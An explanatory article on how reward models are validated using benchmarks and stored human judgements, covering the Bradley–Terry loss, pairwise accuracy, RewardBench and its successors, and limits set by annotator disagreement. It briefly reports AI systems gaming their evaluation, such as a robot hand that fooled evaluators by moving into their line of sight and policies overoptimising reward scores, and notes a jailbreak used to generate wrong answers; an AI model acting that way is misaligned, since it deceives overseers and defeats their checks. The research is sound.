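# Validating reward models with benchmarks and archived human judgements

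## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to validate one without new human judgements?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it on preference data, from humans or other sources, so that better responses should get higher numbers. Reward models stand in for human judges, mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and another model, the policy, learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

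The method took its present form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on tasks for which nobody had written down a reward, such as doing a backflip. They put a learned reward model between the people and the agent because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch and score. With the reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

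The rest depended on the reward model's scores, so it matters whether those scores match what people would have said. The obvious check is to show new outputs to a live evaluator, meaning a person who can judge them now. Sometimes no such person is available, and the only evidence is the judgements people recorded earlier.

### From comparisons to a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who ranked alternative outputs for prompts from a set of about 33,000. They trained the reward model on those rankings, then trained the policy on a further 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

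To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Take a prompt *x* with two outputs *a* and *b*, and write *r* for the score. The model sets the probability that a person prefers *a* to

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

where σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A score gap of 1 gives a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored output, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates who will win.

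Training usually starts from an existing language model. The developers remove the part that predicts the next word and put in a linear layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the following loss small on average over the stored pairs, with *y*<sub>w</sub> for the preferred output and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

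The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the preferred output scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. This loss is still in use. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project on training reasoning models, is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear layer on top, fitted to human preference pairs with the same loss.

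The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score therefore changes no prediction. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore has no fixed meaning on its own, and the loss does not ensure that an output scoring 3.2 on one prompt is better than an output scoring 2.8 on another.

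The formula is also only a rough description of how people choose. It implies that when the gap between two scores is 10, people should pick the lower-scored option less than once in 20,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors took three to five seconds per query, added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero as the choice gets easier.

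### What people use the scores for

The best-known use of a reward model is training a policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's weights. It draws N outputs for a prompt, computes their scores *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>N</sub>, and keeps the output with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used N = 16 and treated the top-scoring output as the system's answer. Either of these uses can push the score past the point where true quality stops rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

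The remaining use is grading, where the reward model scores existing outputs, perhaps to filter training data or to decide which answers go out without review. Using the same pass mark across prompts requires scores with a common zero, which the Bradley–Terry training loss does not provide.

Some automatic scorers work differently. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade outputs. *GRAM* (2025) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which map one output to one score, from generative ones, which take in two outputs and predict a label for the better one. A scalar reward model always yields a consistent order, whereas a judge that works pair by pair can rank A over B, B over C and C over A. There are also hybrids, such as the *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). The difference matters less for validation, because both kinds of scorer give a verdict on a pair, so the same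 stored human verdicts can test either. Malik and colleagues rank both kinds in a single table.

### Pairwise accuracy

The standard measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy, the share of stored pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. Here are five invented pairs.

| Pair | Score of preferred output | Score of rejected output | Gap | Predicted chance of the human verdict | Agrees? |
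|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | 85% | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.9 | +1.2 | 77% | yes |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 | 52% | yes |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 27% | no |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 88% | yes |

Four of the five agree, so pairwise accuracy is 80%. Guessing would give 50% on average.

Accuracy leaves out how far apart the two scores in a pair are and how serious a mistake would be. The scores in pair 3 are almost equal, but the pair counts as much as pair 5. If each of those scores had moved a tenth of a point in the wrong direction, accuracy would have dropped to 60%. If pair 4 concerned the dose of a drug and the others concerned the tone of an email, accuracy would still be 80%.

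Researchers also tend to exclude pairs without a clear winner before computing accuracy. Christiano and colleagues left a comparison out of their database whenever the person could not compare the two clips. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested the confidence of LLM judges only on non-tied pairs. These choices are sensible, but they limit the accuracy figure to cases where people could choose a winner.

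### Why there may be nobody to ask

Live evaluators are usually missing because they are too slow or too expensive. Jung and colleagues give the example of a million pairs of outputs, which would be impractical if not impossible for humans to annotate. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), the gold-standard test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and measure how good the policy is, but this is also prohibitively expensive to do for every candidate.

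In other cases people are available but cannot assess the output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects examples. In one study, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another, a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move into the evaluators' line of sight instead, because they saw only flat images and could not tell the difference.

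New judgements may also be unavailable because the contractors have left, the expert has died, or the panel that set the standard has dissolved. This is easy to overlook in RLHF because the procedure doesn't need the judges to stay. Christiano and colleagues stored each verdict in a database as a triple (the two clips and the preference), and training then drew on that database.

What can be done about a lack of new human judgements depends on the reason for it. If the obstacle is cost, a team can usually afford a few hundred new judgements if the decision matters enough, and can check its other evidence against them. If people cannot assess the output, money does not help, and their old judgements of similar work are suspect for the same reason. If good judges are no longer available, their old judgements may be sound, but nobody can ask them what they meant or how they would judge a kind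 of output that did not exist at the time.

### What evidence remains

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) lists several ways to evaluate a learned reward. One can train a policy on it and measure the policy's behaviour with the true reward, compute a mathematical distance between the learned reward and a reference, or have a person watch what the policy does. Each method needs either the true reward, which nobody has in most applications, or a live evaluator. Without either, validation has to rely on judgements that people have already given.

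A held-out split is a part of the preference data that the developers keep out of training. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, for each reward predictor they trained. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. A random split would have put near-identical requests from one person in both sets and probably inflated the test results.

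A held-out split closely resembles the training data, including its faults. Casper and colleagues argue that when a reward model is tested through the policy it trains, failures in training and testing are correlated because both rely on human approval. A held-out split has a similar problem. If the contractors liked confident-sounding errors, the reward model will have learned to score such errors highly, and it will be marked correct for doing so on the held-out split.

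Curated benchmarks are test sets with deliberately chosen prompts and outputs, and a right answer for each item. RewardBench and its successors are the main examples. The right answers need not come from the people whose preferences trained the reward model, and for some items they come from a program or a mathematical check. This breaks the correlation that Casper and colleagues describe, but it also moves the test further from what any particular user will ask.

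Archives of past verdicts are records that people made for some other purpose and that survive with the items judged, such as votes from a public chatbot comparison site, graded exam scripts, or an editor's decisions with the manuscripts. They can cover real work and expertise that no benchmark does. But nobody designed them as a sample, and the reasons behind the verdicts are often lost.

### Certifying and ranking

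Here, to "certify" a reward model means to state its error rate for a specified population of outputs, at a specified confidence level. For example, we might claim with 90% confidence that the reward model disagrees with the majority of trained readers on at most 10% of pairs of English news summaries written by a particular policy. The confidence level means that the procedure behind the claim would produce a true claim for at least 90% of the samples we could have drawn. Without the population or the confidence level, the 10% describes only the test set.

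Jung and colleagues show that such statements are possible for LLM judges. Using a modest set of human-labelled pairs, they count how often the judge disagrees with people when its confidence is above some threshold, and from that count they compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They start with the strictest threshold and lower it step by step as long as the bound stays within the tolerance. The judge then rules only on pairs where its confidence is above the final threshold.

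They repeated the exercise over 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summary comparisons, using 500 labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement with 90% confidence. They met the target in 90.8% of the splits, whereas taking GPT-4's stated probabilities at face value met it in 42%. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that the same shortcut, with a target of 85%, failed in every run on two of four datasets.

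Obtaining the certificate meant that the judges in the summary experiment ruled on only 55.7% of the pairs. The other 44% go to a human evaluator if one is available and otherwise stay undecided.

The approach also assumes that the labelled items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly and uses existing preference datasets to extend the approach from pairs to sets of 5, 10 or 20 candidates. Outputs from a newer policy, or on a subject that the archive does not cover, can easily violate the assumption.

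Even when the assumption holds, the error rate is an average over the population. Suppose a mistake has serious consequences on 5% of outputs. A reward model could get all of those wrong and still be certified as having an error rate of at most 10%.

Most benchmarks are instead designed to rank reward models. Frick and colleagues built theirs to predict which reward models will produce good policies. Malik and colleagues suggest using theirs to choose an off-the-shelf model in some settings, though they warn that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF training. The absolute score hardly matters for ranking. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because each item has three wrong answers instead of one. Yet across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, scores on the two benchmarks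 had a correlation of 0.97. Someone choosing among those 17 could therefore have used either test, but the two would have given estimates about 20 points apart of how often the chosen model would be wrong about next month's outputs, and the scores alone give no reason to trust either estimate.

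## What do the main reward-model benchmarks test, and who supplied the right answers?

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. Before it, researchers mostly used held-out parts of existing preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues noted that annotators disagree so often that accuracy on the older datasets tops out between 60 and 70%, and that several newer datasets had no test set. So they collected pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer. They argued that a good reward model should be right on every such pair.

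In most later benchmarks, too, the right answer usually follows from how the benchmark's makers produced the outputs, and people check it afterwards, if at all. This avoids much of the disagreement, but it changes what the score measures.

### RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers in four sections, and Lambert and colleagues adapted most of them from existing datasets. The Chat section mostly compares a strong model's answer with a weak model's. In its easiest part, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answer and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, wrote the rejected one. Other pairs come from MT-Bench, a test in which language models grade chatbots' answers, and match an answer graded 10 with one graded 1. Chat Hard consists largely of trick pairs that other researchers made to fool LLM judges. The rejected answer in such a pair may read well but respond to a slightly different question.

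In the Safety section, the right answer is a refusal if the request is dangerous and a normal reply if it only sounds dangerous. The Reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to maths problems with a model's wrong ones.

Lambert and colleagues score each section by pairwise accuracy. The overall score averages the four sections and a fifth one, made up of older human-preference test sets, which counts half because its labels are noisy. The best reward model in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, got 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on the older sets:

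$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

The model was nearly perfect on code and maths but disagreed with about a quarter of the older preference labels. Noise in those labels explains some of the difference, though the scores alone don't show how much.

### RM-Bench

If a benchmark pairs an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca, a reward model could do well just by recognising the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4o to write both answers in most of its pairs. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer differs only in having "entanglement" in place of "superposition". One reward model gave the two answers 4.48 and 4.47. With an extra clause at the end, the wrong answer got 4.66.

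They created wrong answers to chat prompts by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors. Annotators then checked that the original answer was right and that the altered one contained the error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed. They checked code by running unit tests and maths by comparing the outputs with known answers. As in RewardBench, the prompt determines the safety labels, but here an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers.

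GPT-4o also wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Each of the three versions of the right answer is compared with each of the three versions of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing, and averaged about 70% over all comparisons.

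This is good evidence that style affects reward models' scores, because the content was supposed to be the same in every version. However, the labels on the short versions are correct only if GPT-4o kept the error when it summarised the answer.

### RMB, JudgeBench and PPE

RMB and JudgeBench also date from 2024. The prompts in RMB come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and models generated the outputs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) counts 49 real-world scenarios in RMB. According to Malik and colleagues, an LLM judge decided which outputs were better, so a high RMB score mostly shows that a reward model agrees with another model. JudgeBench tests LLM judges. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it as a test of objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, rather than subjective preference.

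Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, is different because one of its two parts consists of people's choices. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, sees outputs from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 leading models appeared equally often. After removing duplicates, personal information and harmful content, they sampled 16,038 votes.

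The votes come from 6,120 people, who contributed fewer than three each on average. Just over half of the prompts are in English, and the rest cover more than a hundred other languages. Pairwise accuracy on this part excludes contests that voters called a tie. Frick and colleagues also use each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots and compare its ranking with the voters' ranking.

For these pairs, the person who asked the question said which answer they liked better, with no planted error or rubric to determine the right one. Nobody checked whether the voters were right, and 2,564 of the prompts involve maths, where a voter may well not know the answer.

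The other part of PPE tests correctness, using 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four models produced 32 outputs, and the original test's checking program marked each as right or wrong. Frick and colleagues mostly dropped prompts that a model got right more than 90% or less than 10% of the time. All the errors are the models' own, which Frick and colleagues prefer because planted errors may look different from real ones. The best reward model picked the right output in 69% of pairs, averaged over the five tests.

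Using these labels as a stand-in for human preference assumes, as Frick and colleagues state, that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased user prompts from WildChat. The outputs come from 20 models and, in some cases, from people. Outside the Ties domain, each item has one right output and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one above all three, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

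This is a stricter test than choosing between two outputs. If the three comparisons were independent, a reward model that gets 80% of pairs right would get all three right only 51% of the time. In practice the comparisons are correlated, so the drop is smaller.

The table shows how Malik and colleagues produced each domain. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in their paper. A system prompt is an instruction the model receives before the user's prompt.

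| Domain | Prompts | Where the wrong outputs come from | What fixed the label | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' own errors, and errors that a system prompt asked for | Two LLM judges agreeing, plus spot checks | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Outputs that break an added constraint | A verifier program, plus manual checks | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Models' own errors | Majority voting, then a manual check of every item | 77.6 |
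| Safety | 450 | Outputs that comply where they should decline | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, then a manual check of every item | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Outputs that answer an altered prompt | The method of construction | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers made for the purpose | Manual checks | 81.2 |

For Factuality, GPT-4o sorted the outputs into accurate and inaccurate. Malik and colleagues then showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the four outputs for each prompt and asked which was the most accurate. They threw out the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30%. They found that reward models did worst on items whose wrong outputs all contained natural errors. This supports Frick and colleagues' worry about planted errors, and suggests that a score on planted errors will overstate how well a reward model catches natural ones. The final set has more planted than natural errors, because natural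 ones were too scarce to fill it.

To test precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u, and used a program to check whether each output obeyed it. All four outputs come from the same model so that their general quality is similar. They also removed constraints that ruined the answers, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. These labels are about as certain as labels can be, but they only show whether an output obeyed the constraint.

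For the maths items, several models each produced five solutions, and the most common final answer became the reference. A small Llama model then graded the solutions against it. The grading was unreliable, so Malik and colleagues checked all 183 items by hand. The maths labels therefore depend much more on human checking than the Factuality labels do.

The Safety domain excludes topics on which people disagree about what a model should do. Each item has one output that refuses, sometimes only partly, and three that comply. A reward model that simply gave higher scores to refusals would therefore do well in this domain, even if it also did so for harmless questions.

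The wrong outputs in Focus answer a slightly different prompt. One user asked for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong output discusses the bomb's effects on post-war international relations. For Focus, Malik and colleagues checked the method but did not filter individual items.

Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The score combines two conditions. Let *C* be the set of correct answers and *W* the set of wrong ones. The first condition is that every correct answer scores above every wrong one:

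$$\min_{c \in C} r(c) > \max_{w \in W} r(w)$$

The second is that the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$\min_{c \in C} r(c) - \max_{w \in W} r(w) > \max_{c \in C} r(c) - \min_{c \in C} r(c)$$

Suppose that a reward model gives red 2.0, green 1.8, violet 1.5 and brown 1.2. All three correct colours score higher than brown, so the first condition holds. But the gap between violet and brown is 0.3, smaller than the 0.5 spread between red and violet, so the second fails. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from violet to red than by switching from brown to violet.

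The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, and the best model gets 84.1. Because the domains differ in size, one Ties item affects the average almost five times as much as one Focus item. The average also hides large differences. The best model is almost perfect on Focus but fails a third of the items on precise instruction following, where the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 61.9. In maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8 and the best model 77.6.

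### What a high score agrees with

Very few of these labels began as a person's choice between two outputs. In RewardBench 2, people mostly had a veto over labels that a program, a model or the construction method had already produced, and in Factuality they rarely used it. A reward model that does well on Factuality agrees with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the items where those two models agree with each other.

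One comparison in the paper suggests that this may matter. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets, and in one of them, the Tulu mixture, GPT-4o had supplied the preferences. They tested both datasets on five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all five cases the Tulu data gave the higher Factuality score, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while the other dataset did better on Safety and Focus. GPT-4o also helped to mark the Factuality test, so reward models trained on its preferences may have had an advantage. The scores are equally consistent with the Tulu data teaching more about facts, and that dataset is more than three times as large.

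Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench 2 and PPE, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and their agreement with PPE's human voters. Recomputing the correlation from the published scores gives about 0.34 if two models that did worse than guessing on RewardBench 2, with scores of 22.1 and 6.1, are left out. Both belong to a group that Malik and colleagues made deliberately bad by reversing the preferences in the training data.

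The other 15 reward models range from 41.4 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2, but their agreement with the voters ranges only from 59.5% to 63.5%. One model that scored 41.4 agreed with 62.2% of the votes, while another that scored 67.1 agreed with 61.1%. These are closely related models from one team, so the exact correlation would not hold for others. Still, RewardBench 2 scores separated the broken reward models from the working ones, though among the working ones a higher score was only weak evidence of better agreement with people.

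This doesn't make the votes the better standard. If a voter preferred a fluent wrong answer to a correct one, a reward model that scores the correct answer higher is right.

These benchmarks are still the usual ones in late 2026. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 30 September 2026) tested a new type of reward model on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The 84.1 on RewardBench 2 is a record from 2025, when Malik and colleagues compared it with LLM judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so current models may be able to score higher.

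Wang and colleagues also give results for older reward models, including these three:

| Benchmark | InternLM2-7B-Reward | Eurus-RM-7B | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 45.5 |
| PPE votes | 62.1 | 59.6 | 62.8 |
| PPE correctness | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| RMB pairs | 67.1 | 65.5 | 72.0 |
| RM-Bench | 67.1 | 69.0 | 67.1 |
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| Average | 61.6 | 61.8 | 61.9 |

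Eurus and Starling have averages within 0.3 points of each other, but which one scores higher depends on the benchmark. Eurus leads by 12.6 points on RewardBench 2, while Starling leads by 3.2 on the human votes, 6.5 on RMB and 5.4 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench tests correctness, so the split can't be explained as Eurus doing better on correctness and Starling on taste. The averages are also hard to interpret because guessing scores about 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the others.

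The benchmarks also leave out items that were hard to label. Malik and colleagues dropped facts on which two models disagreed and safety topics on which people disagree. Liu and colleagues dropped prompts that failed a check. These choices make the labels more reliable, but users' new prompts will include disputed cases, and the benchmark scores don't show how a reward model handles them.

### Newer benchmarks: preferences, persons and law

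All the benchmarks described so far treat an output as equally good or bad for everyone who sends the same prompt. Three benchmarks from 2026 test reward models on cases where general quality is not enough.

Zhou and Li built RMGAP to test whether a reward model changes its ranking when the user wants something different. They described writing style on five scales, such as formality and technicality, with five levels each. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four answers in clearly different styles. Another model read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to fit only that answer. For example, a request to define armed robbery produced a terse, formal answer and a long, casual one. The first was paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and the second with a request for an explanation to use at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each answer is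 therefore the right one for only one of the four new prompts.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best of 24 reward models and judges on pairs, chose correctly in 69.97% of them. The highest accuracy in choosing among all four answers was 49.27%, against 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li also worded each prompt three ways and counted how often a model ranked the four answers identically for all three. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 57.95% of the time. The Qwen3-235B language model, which Zhou and Li asked to rank all four answers at once, was almost as accurate on pairs, at 69.77%, but gave identical rankings only 16.34% of the time.

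RMGAP contains almost no human verdicts. Two language models reviewed the items, GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. Zhou and Li acknowledge that prompts and answers written by people might produce a different ranking of reward models.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds its pairs around individual users. Its questions about arts, lifestyle and society come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that lists what the asker of each question wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that followed the list and a rejected answer that deliberately avoided it, for 2,830 pairs in total. Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged above 4.8 for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones averaged below 1.5.

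The best accuracy was 75.94%, on the lifestyle questions. In the main test, Ma and colleagues withheld the user's history because most reward models have not learned to use it, so these scores do not measure how well the models use information about a person. They also found that adding the raw history lowered the scores. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of the user's likely wishes, the scores recovered and often exceeded the original ones.

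Reward models could beat chance without the history partly because what one user wants overlaps with what most users want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Annotators rated their helpfulness between 4.30 and 4.55, against 4.89 or more for the preferred answers. The top scorer was Gemini 3 Flash, which had written both answers in every pair. The annotators used the list to judge on behalf of the users, who did not vote themselves.

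*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general reward models can judge specialist work. Its 1,331 pairs are in Chinese and cover tasks from recalling a statute to drafting an indictment. People with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, using a reference answer. About 30 models then answered the questions. Fixed rules scored the answers where the result could be checked, as with predicting a criminal sentence, and a language model applied the rubric to the rest. Huang and colleagues paired answers with clearly different scores and kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed which answer was better.

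Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model prompted to compare the answers, did best on the legal pairs with 86.85%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 with 84.1, got 70.85% on the legal pairs, even though guessing gives 50% there and only 25% on RewardBench 2. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B scored lower on RewardBench 2, at 78.4, but higher on RMGAP and on the legal pairs, at 78.14%, so a team choosing between the two for legal work by their RewardBench 2 scores would have picked the worse one.

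The legal benchmark shares some weaknesses with the older ones. Strong commercial models wrote a large share of the preferred answers, so a judge could score higher by recognising their style. Liu and colleagues raised the same objection to pairing strong models with weak ones. Huang and colleagues also kept only the pairs on which the annotator confirmed the automatic verdict, so the benchmark leaves out the cases where a lawyer would have overruled that verdict.

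Huang and colleagues also tried giving the judges the reference answer along with the two candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.85% to 91.81%, and Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, rose from 77.84% to 86.14%. But on drafting tasks, where the document can be written in many acceptable ways, GPT-4o dropped from 68.55% to 65.32% with the reference.

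## How much can agreement show when the human judges disagree with one another?

If two people compare the same two outputs and pick different winners, a reward model can agree with only one of them. Disagreement between people therefore limits how high a reward model can score against human labels. It also makes any score below the limit harder to interpret.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Random choices would give 50%. Experts don't always agree more often than this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals, and the researchers initially agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time.

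Some published agreement figures don't measure how often humans agree with each other. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that the majority of their expert reviewers agreed with an LLM judge in 83.3% of cases, but this doesn't show how often the experts agreed among themselves. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *DualEval* 68–81% agreement on comparisons between chatbots, but the preferences came from a reward model.

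### If people disagree because of random slips

Suppose that every pair has a better output and that each label is wrong with probability *e* because the labeller slipped. Let *a* be the reward model's true accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the better output. It agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If each labeller is independently wrong with probability *e*, two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1−*e*)² + *e*². An agreement rate of 73% gives *e* ≈ 0.16. A perfect reward model would then agree with about 84% of the labels, because the other 16% are wrong.

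Solving the first equation for *a* turns a score into an estimate of true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

With *e* = 0.16, a score of 70% implies a true accuracy of 79%, and a score of 80% implies 94%. A reward model that scores 73% has a true accuracy of 84%, the same as one labeller. So a reward model that is more accurate than a single labeller can score above the rate at which labellers agree with each other.

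### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. If they instead always agreed on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, two people would still agree 73% of the time overall, because they would agree by chance on half of the split pairs. The best possible reward model would then score 73% rather than 84%, because it could do no better than chance on the split pairs.

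These two cases are the extremes. If a share *m* of people favour the more popular output in a pair, the best expected score against one person's vote is *m*. Two people agree on that pair with probability *m*² + (1−*m*)², which is never more than *m*. The best average score is therefore at least the agreement rate, and for a given agreement rate it is highest when every pair is equally contested. With 73% agreement, it lies between 73% and 84%.

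The calculation also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If most of them are misled by the same confident-sounding error, they will agree, and the calculation will count their labels as correct.

The assumption that every pair has one better output can also fail. Suppose that 84% of readers prefer short answers, 16% prefer long ones, and nobody makes mistakes. Two random readers comparing a short answer with a long one would agree 73% of the time. A reward model that always prefers the short answer would score 84%, which counts as perfect under the calculation, but it would be wrong for the same 16% of readers every time. Collecting more votes and taking the majority would only remove those readers' preferences from the labels.

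### TASTE

TASTE, from Anthropic's Fellows Program, gives some evidence on why experts disagree and how much discussion helps. Its pairs are drawn from AI safety research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, three for each of 45 questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety and assigned four to each question.

The researchers first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and stating whether their confidence on that question was weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

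Two people who have just talked will agree partly because they talked. So Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Only the preferences held with strong confidence after discussion were clearly better than chance, and they made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

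Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals in which one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. The two proposals could come from different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

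Often no single researcher in the other discussion groups had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. The labelled winner got the higher score in 77% of cases across the 85 pairs without ties. Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional figure of 83%, which covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

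Both figures are rough. When Baig and colleagues randomly varied which pairs they removed to meet the ten-appearance limit, the 77% estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark also depends heavily on that person's taste.

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so most of the models were indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. This is probably because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which Baig and colleagues had asked the researchers not to focus on.

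It isn't clear how much worse the models are than people. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the benchmark's authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

A model could score higher than 77%. Suppose disagreement came only from independent errors. If the labels were perfect and the comparison scores picked the wrong winner 23% of the time, agreement would be 77% and a perfect model would score 100%. If the errors were all in the labels instead, agreement would be the same, but a perfect model would score only 77%. The labels went through stricter filters than the comparison scores, so they probably contain fewer errors, but the data don't show how many.

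Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
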